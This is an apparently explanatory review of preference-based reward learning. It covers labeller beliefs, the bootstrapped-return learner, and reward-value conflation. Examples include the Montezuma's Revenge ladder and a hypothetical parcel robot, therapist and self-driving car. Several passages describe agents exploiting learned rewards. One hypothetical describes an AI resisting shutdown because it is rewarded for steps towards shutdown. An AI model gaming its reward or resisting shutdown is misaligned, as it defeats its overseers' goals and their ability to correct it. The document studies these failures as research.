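Marklund and Van Roy tested the learner in a simulation with two artificial labellers. Both want a robot on a 5-by-5 grid to reach the top right corner and stay there, so their true reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both expect the robot to move closer to the goal with 90% probability at each step and otherwise stay put. The first labeller knows that the walls are solid, and the second thinks the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side.

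The difference matters most in the corners. From the bottom left corner, the goal is eight steps away for the first labeller but only two for the second. Each attempted step makes 0.9 steps of progress on average, so the first labeller expects to lose about 8.9 points compared with starting at the goal, and the second about 2.2.

Each clip was a random walk of length 3 from a random cell. Both labellers chose between clips using the logistic formula and bootstrapped returns, each with its own value function. The learner kept a table of 50 numbers, one reward and one value per cell, and adjusted them to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed comparisons in which both clips ended in the same cell.

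The error is the root mean squared difference between the learned reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the true reward. With roughly 15,000 comparisons it fell to 0.1, and the learner recovered the same reward from both labellers. Putting the highest reward in a wrong cell would have given an error of at least 0.2, so the learner had found the goal.

Fifteen thousand comparisons is a lot for 25 cells. Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 human comparisons per task to train their simulated robots, but they measured the robots' performance, which may not require such an accurate reward. Marklund and Van Roy measured the error in the reward itself and did not train a robot on it.

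The number of comparisons needed also depends on how strongly the labellers' expectations vary. When the researchers multiplied the first labeller's values by 2, 4 and 8, learning slowed considerably. This follows from the logistic curve. If p is the probability of picking one clip, the information a label gives about a small change in reward is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for two clips that score the same, about 0.1 for a gap of 2 points and about 0.0003 for a gap of 8. If two clips differ by 2 points because of where they end, multiplying the values by 4 widens the gap to 8. The labeller then almost always picks the clip with the better ending, whatever happened before it, so the label is about 300 times less informative about the rewards.

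### Clips that end in the same place

The remedy is to compare clips that end in the same state. The labeller may expect anything at all from that state, but the expectation is the same for both clips, so it drops out:

[G(A) + V(s)] − [G(B) + V(s)] = G(A) − G(B)

When the researchers made all clips end in the same state, the learner needed fewer comparisons, and the reduction was largest where they had inflated the values most. Using a single end state also leaves the learner fewer unknowns to estimate, because the values no longer matter.

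This repair works for the standard method too, so a developer could keep an existing learner and change only the choice of clips. If both clips in each pair end in the same state, a labeller who judges by bootstrapped return makes exactly the choices that the partial-return formula predicts. In the staircase example, the developer could show two routes that both end at the foot of the stairs. The labeller would still believe that the robot can climb, but this belief would raise both routes' scores equally.

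Pairs of clips that end in the same state are easy to find on a grid of 25 cells. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so its clips could only end in similar states, and the labeller might still expect different things from them. If labellers take the starting position into account, as they did in the delivery game, the clips also need to start in the same state.

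### Which learner suits which labeller

The bootstrapped formula may be a poor description of how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy therefore asked what each learner would recover if the labeller judged in one of the other ways. The table gives their answers for unlimited data. Learners that need the dynamics are given the true ones.

| The labeller judges by | Partial-return learner | Advantage learner | Bootstrapped learner |
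|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Aligned | Not guaranteed | Aligned |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Bootstrapped return, any beliefs | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Aligned |

In every row, the bootstrapped learner does at least as well as the others. It handles partial-return labels because partial return is the special case in which V is 0 everywhere.

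An advantage learner can fail on the same labels. In the paper's example, a robot is in a good state or a bad one, and it can stay or move to the other. In the good state, staying has a slightly negative reward and moving has a reward of zero. In the bad state, every action has a reward of -1. A labeller who counts only immediate reward prefers the clip in which the robot leaves the good state. An advantage learner treats that preference as accounting for the consequences, so it learns that the robot should move to the bad state.

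The table row for cumulative advantage with true beliefs repeats the result on potential-based shaping from the delivery game. The row below it shows the method's main weakness, which is that the bootstrapped learner fails like the others when a labeller with false beliefs judges each action by its advantage. In the row of seven cells, the labeller thinks that a step left from cell 1 reaches the treasure, so that action has the highest possible advantage, 0. The error is attached to the action, not to the state where the clip ends, so it becomes part of the learned reward. Walking right from cell 1 has a total advantage of −5. A robot trained on this reward pushes against the wall forever, because doing so carries no penalty.

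This failure occurs only if the labeller scores the push by where it should have led, even though the clip shows the robot still in cell 1. Suppose the labeller instead scores what the clip shows, comparing the believed value of the last cell with that of the first. The push then scores −1 + 9 − 9 = −1, so a robot that keeps pushing loses a point each time. Walking right still loses 5 points in total, so the robot walks to the treasure. The false values do no harm here because they act as a shaping bonus, which can use any function of the state.

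Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this second way of judging the change in expected return. They distinguish it from regret to handle games of chance, where an action's outcome can differ from what a well-informed person would expect. In a game without chance, a false belief can also make the outcome differ from what the labeller expects. People would probably score the actual outcome when a clip plainly shows a robot hitting a wall, and rely on the imagined outcome when the real one is hard to see.

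The human labels from the delivery game fit this second way of judging fairly well, except that people subtracted only about half of the starting value. The bootstrapped formula has no term for the starting state, but in a game without chance the learner can represent this partial subtraction as a half-strength shaping bonus in the reward, which again leaves the best policy unchanged. Marklund and Van Roy also mention that one could add a separate term for the starting state, which would make the formula strictly more general.

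### Tests and related methods since 2024

The closest test with real people came before the paper. In an appendix, Knox and colleagues tried a formula that adds the value of the last state to the partial return, since they thought it plausible that people ignore the starting state. When they trained on the human labels from the delivery game, the regret formula matched or beat this one at every amount of data. This is some evidence against leaving out the starting state. But it doesn't test whether a separately fitted value function can absorb false beliefs, because they calculated the values from the candidate reward and the true dynamics, and their screening had removed many of the people who misunderstood the game.

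Later work has used the formula more than tested it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* adopts it to describe how people choose, but with correct values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the formula is close to the change in expected return, but leave it to future work. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* leaves full training on human labels to future work. So the evidence that a learner can undo a false belief's effect in this way still comes from artificial labellers who follow the assumed formula exactly.

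The labeller's forecast in *SP3O* may also be wrong, by up to ν in either direction, but the method has no separate value function to collect the error. The paper instead limits how much damage the error can do when the learner estimates how good a policy is. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is off by no more than

(1 / (1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

where L is the number of steps in a segment and N is the number of steps the labeller watches per update. Longer segments shrink the second term, because the labeller sees more of what happens and the forecast starts later. They increase the first term, because the same viewing time covers fewer segments.

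With the discount factor of 0.99 that the paper uses for most of its robots, the second term shrinks slowly as segments get longer. A 5-step segment leaves 96% of the labeller's error, and a 50-step segment still leaves 61%. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the viewing time allowed, as the bound predicts. But the artificial labeller in the robot experiments took its forecasts from what actually happened next in the same run, so these experiments don't test the effect of a systematic false belief.

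One could also ask people about the dynamics directly. *RENEW* (2026) shows people trajectories generated by a world model, a learned simulation of the environment, and asks which are physically plausible. It uses the same logistic formula but scores each trajectory by its probability under the world model, so the answers train the model's dynamics rather than a reward function. In the paper's example, which resembles the wrap-around grid, a faulty world model produces a trajectory that teleports through a wall. Someone judging by reward may prefer this trajectory because it reaches the goal sooner, but someone judging by plausibility will reject it because walls are solid.

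In that example, the person is right about the walls and the world model is wrong. A labeller who thinks the grid wraps around would call the teleporting trajectory plausible, and training on this answer would copy the false belief into the world model. But the answer would also reveal the belief, so a developer who knows the wall is solid could correct the labeller before asking which clip is better, or pair clips so that the belief's effects cancel out.

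## An arcade agent stuck on a ladder: a wrong reward from correct beliefs

Telling the labeller about the wall corrects a false belief, but a partial-return learner would still treat the labeller's forecasts as rewards, which can go badly wrong. An agent trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge illustrates this failure, and a three-state example shows that it can happen even when the labeller's beliefs and forecasts are all correct.

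### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a rope, jump over a skull and climb a ladder to reach a key. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* trained an agent on these steps in reverse order, because an agent that starts from the beginning almost never reaches the key by chance.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on this and eight other games without showing them the score. They added recordings of an expert player to the method of Christiano and colleagues. The agent first imitated the expert, then trained on a surrogate reward fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest during training. In most runs, a script supplied the labels by comparing the points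 scored in each clip. The agent averaged about 3,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge with these labels and some automatic ones that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's. An agent trained on the real score averaged 4,640.

The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the new agent did much worse. Its surrogate reward rose while its game score fell. A video of one such agent shows it climbing to the top of the ladder and staying there.

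The agent received no signal when a game ended, so it learned as if the task went on forever. Its discount factor was 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 at every step worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. If the agent got 1 per step on the top rung and 50 once for the key, it would earn more by staying on the ladder unless it could soon get about 50 more elsewhere.

The parcel robot loitered in the corridor because its fitted scores were all too high by the same amount. That kind of error can't explain why the arcade agent got stuck on the ladder. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every step's reward adds the same total to every policy, so the reward model must have scored the ladder higher than other places.

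### Where the ladder's reward came from

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, proposes that the learned reward function assigned reward to climbing the ladder because climbing it leads to the key. The surrogate reward in the video is high while the agent climbs, which fits this explanation.

It is less clear that a labeller's expectations were responsible. Van Roy's lecture notes attribute the agent's behaviour on the ladder to human choices in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, but those experiments didn't include Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues did only one run of the game with human labels, and it failed, whereas the reward models they froze came from successful runs. The labels behind the ladder behaviour therefore very probably came from the script, which counts points and has no expectations about the game.

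Such a script can still produce a reward for climbing. A clip of the agent taking the key may also show it climbing the last few rungs. The partial-return formula constrains only the clip's total reward, so the learner can credit some of that reward to the climbing. The agent rarely reaches the key, so few labels help determine how the credit should be split. Ibarz and colleagues found that their learned rewards generally matched the score less well over 25 steps than over 1,000, and that agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. The automatic labels may also have contributed, since they favoured whatever the expert was doing, including climbing.

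More labels can correct this kind of error. If the script keeps labelling while the agent trains, clips of the agent sitting on the ladder will tie with other clips that score nothing, and the ladder's surrogate reward will fall. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) likewise argues for collecting feedback throughout training, because nobody can correct a loophole the agent finds after the feedback has stopped. Ibarz and colleagues saw the agent keep exploiting the reward only when the reward model was frozen.

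The human labels are better evidence that expectations matter. The contractors had instructions to judge only what they saw, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour the paper calls "reward pits", even though new labels arrived about every six hours. A labeller who values progress will keep preferring a clip at the top of the ladder to one at the bottom, so more such labels reinforce the error.

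In Pong and Breakout, the contractors gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points. They were right that hitting the ball helps a player win, but the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Breakout, the contractors may simply have been following instructions, if Ibarz and colleagues reused the wording that Christiano and colleagues gave their own contractors, which listed hitting the ball among the things to look for. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Pong mentioned only getting the ball past a paddle.

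Rewarding a means to a goal doesn't always do harm. In the shooting game Beamrider, agents trained on human labels played better than agents trained on the script's labels, probably because the contractors rewarded useful intermediate steps.

### Conflation of reward and value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call the error *conflation* of reward and value. A surrogate reward r̂ conflates the two if

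c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. Here r is the true reward and V is the value of each state under an optimal policy. The numbers c and k allow for rescaling and shifting, which don't change the best policy in a task that never ends. The degree of conflation, β, is the share of value in the mixture. At β = 1 the surrogate is simply the value function.

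As in the Alignment Theorem, V counts future rewards relative to the long-run average per step.

The paper then proves that a standard learner can reach β = 1. Suppose every clip shows a single step, and the two clips in a pair start in the same state s and end in states x and y. The labeller compares bootstrapped returns, and the learner assumes that the labeller compares partial returns, which here include the rewards of both states in the clip. The shared starting state cancels in both cases:

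- labeller's difference: [r(s) + V(x)] − [r(s) + V(y)] = V(x) − V(y)
- learner's difference: [r̂(s) + r̂(x)] − [r̂(s) + r̂(y)] = r̂(x) − r̂(y)

With unlimited labels, the learner matches every choice probability exactly, so the two differences are equal. If chains of such comparisons link every pair of states, r̂ equals V plus a constant.

The true reward no longer appears in the labeller's difference, so these comparisons show only where the labeller would like the robot to be. With longer clips, the difference includes some of the true reward, and the standard learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

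### A robot that keeps its parcel

The paper's example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. The parcel robot can illustrate them if it now collects one parcel after another all day.

| State | What the robot can do | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Keep waiting, or try to collect a parcel, which succeeds with probability ε | 0 |
| Carrying | Hold the parcel, or deliver it | −1 |
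| Delivered | Go back to waiting | M |

The labeller wants the highest average reward per step. Let M = 20 and ε = 1/30. A robot that collects and delivers whenever it can spends an average of 30 steps waiting, one carrying and one in the delivered state. Each cycle lasts 32 steps on average and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or 19/32 ≈ 0.59 per step. This policy is the best possible. The worst is to collect a parcel and hold it forever, which earns an average of −1 per step.

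Suppose the surrogate reward is correct except that carrying earns 1 instead of −1. Delivering earns an average surrogate reward of (1 + 20) / 32, or about 0.66, while holding the parcel earns 1 at every step. A robot trained on this surrogate therefore holds the parcel forever, and its true average reward is −1.

If parcels are twice as easy to collect (ε = 1/15), the same mistake does no harm. A cycle then takes 17 steps, so delivering earns 21/17 ≈ 1.24 per step, more than the 1 per step from holding. In general, holding earns more than delivering if the surrogate reward for carrying exceeds εM / (1 + ε), which is about 0.65 for ε = 1/30 and 1.25 for ε = 1/15.

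A small degree of conflation is enough to cross that threshold. Mixing 11% value with 89% true reward gives carrying a surrogate reward of about 1 and leaves delivery at almost 20. The tipping point is about 9% value for ε = 1/30 and 13% for ε = 1/15. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that in this example, however small the degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the best policy under the surrogate the worst one under the true reward. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for 10% conflation would mean a delivery reward above 900, but the failure can occur at a much lower reward, as it does here.

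### What a well-informed labeller teaches the robot

The learned reward is worse than the assumed surrogate reward of 1. Suppose the labeller knows exactly how the robot and the parcels behave, again with ε = 1/30. A robot carrying a parcel earns 19 over two steps and is then waiting again. Two average steps earn about 1.2, so carrying is worth 19 − 1.2 = 17.8 points more than waiting. By the same reasoning, the delivered state is worth 20 − 0.6 = 19.4 points more than waiting.

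This labeller makes sensible choices. It prefers a clip in which the robot delivers its parcel to one in which the robot keeps holding it about 83% of the time, and it almost always prefers collecting a parcel to waiting. The learner reproduces these choices by assigning rewards of 0 to waiting, 17.8 to carrying and 19.4 to delivered, which ranks the states in a reasonable order.

But the robot can hold a parcel at every step and deliver one only about every 32 steps. Holding averages a surrogate reward of 17.8 per step, while delivering averages (17.8 + 19.4) / 32, or about 1.2, so the robot never delivers.

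Easier parcels no longer prevent this. With ε = 1/15, holding earns 16.8 and delivering about 2.1. The paper shows that a robot trained on the learned reward holds its parcel whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

which is about 1.04 for ε = 1/30 and 1.08 for ε = 1/15. Delivering is worth the effort only if M is above 1. So in almost every case where the labeller would want deliveries at all, a robot trained in this way makes none.

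The theorem assumes unlimited data, which is demanding here. With a gap of 17.8 points, the labeller would pick waiting over collecting about once in 54 million comparisons, so no real dataset could measure the gap. But the conclusion hardly depends on the gap's exact size. If the learner gets the difference in reward between carrying and delivered right, the robot will hold its parcel as long as the surrogate reward for carrying is more than about 0.05 above that for waiting.

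The exact advantage would not have this effect, because it subtracts the value of the state the robot leaves. The robot would then lose about 1.6 points for each step it spent holding the parcel.

### When conflation does serious harm

Treating value as reward was harmless for the well-informed labeller at the staircase, where it sent the robot to the ramp. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy identify two conditions that make a task especially sensitive to the error:

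1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but they earn well below the average reward.

Deliveries meet the first condition and holding a parcel meets the second. The key and the ladder roughly fit as well. The agent can take the key only once per game, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely without scoring. Hand-written rewards for progress have led to similar loops in a boat race and a bicycle simulation.

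The two conditions are an informal generalisation. The theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a broader theorem to future work. It also says that real learned rewards are unlikely to be the exact mixture of reward and value that its definition requires. In Private Eye, another of the Atari games, an agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the reward model also assigned reward for nearly catching the suspect. The paper treats rewarding near misses as a separate kind of error.

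The paper's more serious examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment often practise resisting a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose a developer learns a reward from choices between transcripts of therapy sessions, and the reward gives credit for each short period of resistance. A cured patient stops coming, so the system could earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The developer would presumably notice and fix this, but the system might then repeat some other intermediate step.

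This loop arises only if training adds up reward over many sessions. If the developer scored each transcript separately, as with chat assistants, the system might still give a one-minute exercise to a patient who was ready for a longer one.

In the other hypothetical, a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutdown. The system could then stay on to keep taking those steps. The usual argument is that AI systems might resist shutdown because almost any goal is easier to achieve while running. Here the system would stay on because it was rewarded for approaching shutdown as if that were the goal. It would need a preparatory step it could repeat, and the paper doesn't give an example of one.

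### Two separate faults

The proof that the learner recovers V doesn't assume that V is correct, so given the same kind of comparisons, the learner recovers whatever values the labeller has in mind. The table compares three labellers who all want deliveries, with M = 20 and a true ε of 1/30. The surrogate rewards are relative to waiting.

| What the labeller believes | Surrogate reward for carrying | Surrogate reward for delivered | What the robot does | True average |
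|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 17.8 | 19.4 | Holds its parcel | −1 |
| A new parcel is always ready to collect | 6.3 | 13.7 | Holds its parcel | −1 |
| The robot loses every parcel it picks up | −1 | 20 | Delivers | 0.59 |

The third labeller believes that carrying a parcel leads to nothing further, so they value carrying at just the cost of one step. This labeller's values happen to equal the true rewards, so the learner recovers the true reward. The case is contrived, because the labeller would have to keep this belief while watching clips of successful deliveries. But it shows that a false belief can cancel out the learner's error. Correcting the third labeller's belief would stop the agent delivering parcels, while correcting the second's would only further raise the surrogate reward for carrying.

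A surrogate reward can therefore be wrong because the learner ignores the labeller's expectations, even when those expectations are correct, so a wrong reward is not evidence that the labeller is mistaken. False expectations are a separate fault, and giving the labeller better information fixes only that one. With varied enough clips, the bootstrapped learner stops ignoring the labeller's expectations and could recover the same reward from all three labellers.

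## A car near a cliff: labellers who misjudge the agent's skill

A labeller can know the roads perfectly and still misjudge how well the car will drive on them. Suppose a developer is training a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road takes 4 steps and the long one takes 10. The car loses 1 point per step, gains 200 for arriving, and loses 200 if it goes over the edge, which ends the trip. A car that never slips scores 196 by the cliff and 190 inland, so a labeller who expects perfect driving prefers the clip in which the car turns towards the cliff. But a car that falls scores nearly 400 points less than one that arrives, so the cliff road is better only if the chance of a fall is below about 1.5%. If the finished car falls on one trip in ten, it averages about 156 points on the cliff road.

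Sylee Dandekar and colleagues study labels of this kind in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, first posted in June 2025 and published in 2026. In the regret model from the delivery game, the labeller judges each action as if perfect behaviour will follow. They generalise this model by letting the labeller expect any behaviour, good or bad.

### A preference model that includes the expected driver

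The belief-based preference model begins with the policy that the labeller thinks the agent will follow after training. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward the labeller expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows this imagined policy. Let V(s) be the value of s under the same policy. Then Q − V is the advantage of the action as the labeller sees it, and a segment's score is the discounted sum of these advantages:

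S(A) = Σ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)]

The probability that the labeller picks A over B is the logistic function of α [S(A) − S(B)], where α sets how reliably the labeller picks the segment with the higher score. If the labeller imagines a perfect agent and α and γ are both 1, S is the negative of regret and the formula reduces to the regret model.

The paper illustrates the model with a small decision problem. An agent chooses between a safe option, which leads to 0 points, and a risky one. After the risky option it has to make one more move, which either wins 10 points or loses 10. If it makes the losing move with probability q, the risky option is worth

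10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

which is positive only if q is below 0.5. The labeller's choice therefore depends on which side of 0.5 they place the agent.

| The labeller expects | The agent's actual q | Label | Result | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.7 | Risky | −4 | 0 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.4 | Risky | 2 | 2 |
| q = 0.7 | 0.1 | Safe | 0 | 8 |

In the second row, the labeller badly overrates the agent, but the error is harmless because both numbers are below 0.5. In the third row, the labeller underrates the agent and gives up 8 points. A labeller who followed the regret model would assume q = 0 and always prefer the risky option, however clumsy the agent was.

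From the labeller's position, the second move is a risk even though the agent makes it deliberately. A label on the first choice influences only that choice, so the labeller can't control what the agent does afterwards.

Fitting a separate value function doesn't reliably remove this kind of error, because the labeller judges by cumulative advantage and has false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy's learner has no guarantee in that case.

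### What the labeller ought to believe

Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers often should not picture perfect driving, even when the developer wants the car to drive perfectly. They consider every possible way of labelling a fixed set of clip pairs. Each way leads to a trained policy, and one of these policies performs best. The ideal belief is any belief that would make the labeller choose the labels that lead to that policy. It concerns what the agent will be able to do after training, and working it out might require knowledge that no labeller has, such as how the training algorithm responds to each label.

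Labellers would ideally imagine perfect behaviour if the developer could collect unlimited noise-free labels and the agent could carry out any policy. But real agents have limited data, limited network capacity and sometimes unreliable motors, so the best policy they can reach may be one that allows for their own mistakes.

An older version of this point comes from reinforcement learning. The artint.info textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* compares two algorithms for an agent that sometimes takes random steps to explore. Q-learning estimates the value of each action assuming no random steps follow, while SARSA estimates its value given how the agent actually behaves, including its random steps. In the chapter's example, the agent can first go right or go up, towards a dangerous area.

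| Random steps counted | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.28 | 19.48 |
| 10% | 13.95 | 13.04 |
| 20% | 7.90 | 9.27 |

The better first move changes somewhere between 10% and 20%. The chapter also describes a robot that should keep away from the top of a staircase while it explores, even if the best route passes there. The robot can stop exploring later, but a car with poor control may always need the wider margin.

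### How much a false belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define agent-labeller disagreement as the difference δ between the ideal Q and the labeller's Q for one action in one state. They then bound the damage:

J(policy from the mistaken labels) ≥ J(best achievable policy) − δ / (1 − γ)

Here J is the expected discounted return. The theorem assumes that every clip shows a single step and that the labeller always picks the clip with the higher score. It also assumes that the agent stores its policy as a table with one entry per state, that training produces a policy without randomness which respects every label, and that the labeller is wrong about only one action in one state. The proof has four steps:

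1. When two one-step clips start in the same state, V cancels. The trained agent therefore takes whichever action the labeller's Q ranks highest in each state.
2. An error about one action can change the policy only in that action's state, and only if it changes which action ranks first.
3. If it does, the new choice is at most δ worse than the old one, because an error of δ was enough to swap them.
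4. A result by Kakade and Langford from 2002 turns this into a total loss, which is the loss per visit multiplied by the discounted number of visits to that state. That number can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 point can make the agent lose up to 100 points, but only if it returns to the same state at every step. The turn-off to the cliff road comes once per trip, so an error of δ about that turn makes the agent lose at most δ.

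Step 3 works only if δ measures the labeller's distance from the actions' true values under the best achievable policy. The paper defines δ more loosely, as the distance to the nearest ideal belief, and several beliefs can count as ideal. Suppose the agent in the small decision problem will always win, so the risky option is worth 10 points. Any labeller who puts q below 0.5 gives the right label, so all those beliefs are ideal. A labeller who puts q at 0.501 values the risky option at −0.02 and picks the safe one. The nearest ideal belief is only about 0.02 points away, so with γ = 0.9 the bound would allow a loss of at most about 0.2. But the agent loses the whole prize, worth 9 points after discounting. The bound holds if δ is instead the distance from the true value of 10 points.

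Assuming a single error is also artificial, since a person who overrates the car's steering will overrate many actions at once. The paper extends the result to several errors by replacing δ with the largest of them. This is valid when the errors are in different states. But if the labeller overrates one action and underrates another in the same state, the errors add up, and the loss per visit can reach twice the largest error.

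### Random steps on a 7-by-7 grid

To see what happens outside these assumptions, the researchers simulated an agent on a grid with one goal worth 200 points, two cliff cells worth −200 and a cost of 1 for every other step. The agent had a built-in flaw: with a fixed probability ε, it took a random action instead of the one it intended. The flaw stood in for anything that might limit a real agent, such as weak motors or too small a network. (An agent that slips on 10% of its steps behaves just like a careful agent on a slippery floor, so a mistake about its skill here has the same effect as a mistake about the dynamics.)

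A script labelled clips from 100 random trips using the belief-based formula, assuming the best policy for an agent with noise ε′, which could differ from the true ε. Contrastive Preference Learning, a method derived from the regret model, then trained the agent's policy directly from the labels. The table gives the average returns, with 95% intervals ranging from ±0.05 to ±0.32.

| Noise the labeller assumes | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
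|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The best figure in each column is in bold. The researchers expected returns to fall as the labeller's assumption moved away from the truth, and the correct assumption gives the best result in three of the four columns. When the labeller assumed a perfect agent but the agent was very noisy, it learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

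The second column goes against this pattern. When the agent took random actions 10% of the time, labels from someone who knew this led to a return of 1.47, while labels from someone who thought the agent was perfect led to 3.11. The gap is far too large to be chance variation in the averages. It is consistent with the paper's definition of the ideal belief as whichever one leads to the best policy, but it contradicts the simpler advice that telling labellers the truth about the agent gives the best results. One possible reason is that the training method was designed for labels that assume perfect behaviour, and may learn more from them even when they are slightly wrong about the agent.

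Returns also do not fall steadily as the error grows. When the true noise level was 0.5, a labeller who assumed 0.1 produced a lower return than one who assumed 0, although 0.1 is closer to the truth. Underrating a perfect agent lowered the return by between 4.4 and 6.2 points, whereas treating the noisiest agent as perfect lowered it by only 1.1. On this grid, a labeller unsure of the agent's skill would therefore do better to guess high, but a different arrangement of cliffs could easily reverse that.

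The returns are also low. A direct trip to the goal would earn about 190 points before discounting, so the table is more useful for comparing beliefs than for judging how well the agents drove. Dandekar and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Watching the car drive well or crash

A script generated the grid labels using whatever belief the researchers specified. To test whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their choices, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and showed them clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers chose driving because most people already understand its rules and trade-offs.

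Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The safe-priming group first watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. The unsafe-priming group first watched a video in which the car drifted across lanes and crashed into obstacles. Both videos began from the same position. These two groups also answered a question about which skills the car still needed to learn. The control group watched no video.

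Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair showed the same path for the same length of time. In one clip the car drove faster, and a mistake could end badly, for example with the car hitting a pedestrian. In the other it drove more cautiously. A person who trusts the car has less reason to give up the time saved by driving faster.

The researchers collected data from 259 people, of whom 146 passed two attention checks. They randomly removed 4 people from each of the two larger groups, leaving 46 per group for analysis. They averaged each person's answers so that every participant counted once, and used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

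The three groups differed significantly (p = 0.033), and so did the safe and unsafe groups (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta between the safe and unsafe groups was 0.31, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap in scores) to 1 (no overlap). If one person were drawn at random from each of these two groups, the person from the higher-scoring group would have the higher average about two times in three, a noticeable shift from a single short video. But neither primed group differed significantly from the control group, so the results don't show whether the good driving, the crash or both caused the difference.

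The confidence filter is the most serious weakness. Participants reported their confidence after watching the videos, which may have changed it. Suppose both groups would choose the fast clip in half the pairs, but the people who saw the crash feel extremely confident only when they choose the cautious one. If the analysis keeps only extremely confident answers, that group will look more cautious even though the videos changed nobody's choices. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) warns that dropping answers or people by a criterion the treatment could have affected can distort the estimated effect, even in a randomised experiment. The filter was meant to remove confused answers, and it may have done so. An analysis of all the answers would show how much the result depends on the filter.

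The attention checks raise a similar worry, since they came after the priming videos and removed 44% of the participants. To pass, a participant had to strongly prefer, with extreme confidence, a car that drove normally over one that hit a guardrail and, in a second comparison, over one that ran a red light. The three groups ended up almost equal in size, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that the same kinds of people remained in each. Moving the checks before the videos would avoid this problem, but the clip of a crash might then prime everyone. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off for survey experiments in general in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*.

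An earlier experiment supports the basic idea with a different kind of feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A slider let them respond to each step with anything from treats (50) to a mild electric shock (−50). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route. The average response to its first step was 9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved acceptably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well.

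So people judged the same step differently depending on what they had seen the dog do before. Their feedback resembles an advantage measured against the dog's usual behaviour, except that people punished a dog for repeating its usual route, which has an advantage of 0. The cliff road differs because both clips start in the same state, so the car's usual performance from there cancels when the labeller compares them. Only what the labeller expects to happen after each clip can then change the choice, and the dog experiment didn't test that.

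The crash video might also have worked without changing anyone's opinion of the car. It could have reminded people how bad accidents are and made them care more about safety. A fourth group that watched a crash by a different car would help separate these explanations.

Dandekar and colleagues also told all the groups that their answers would help to improve a self-driving car, so that people would think about how a learning agent might behave. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to research by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Participants may therefore have chosen the cautious clip because they thought it would teach the car better, regardless of what they thought of the driving.

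The grid experiment shows that a false belief can damage a policy when a script provides the labels, and the driving study suggests that a video can change what people choose. But nobody trained a car on the human labels, and no experiment yet shows that the change in people's choices is large enough to make a trained car drive worse, or that a more accurate video would make it drive better.

### Showing labellers what the car can do

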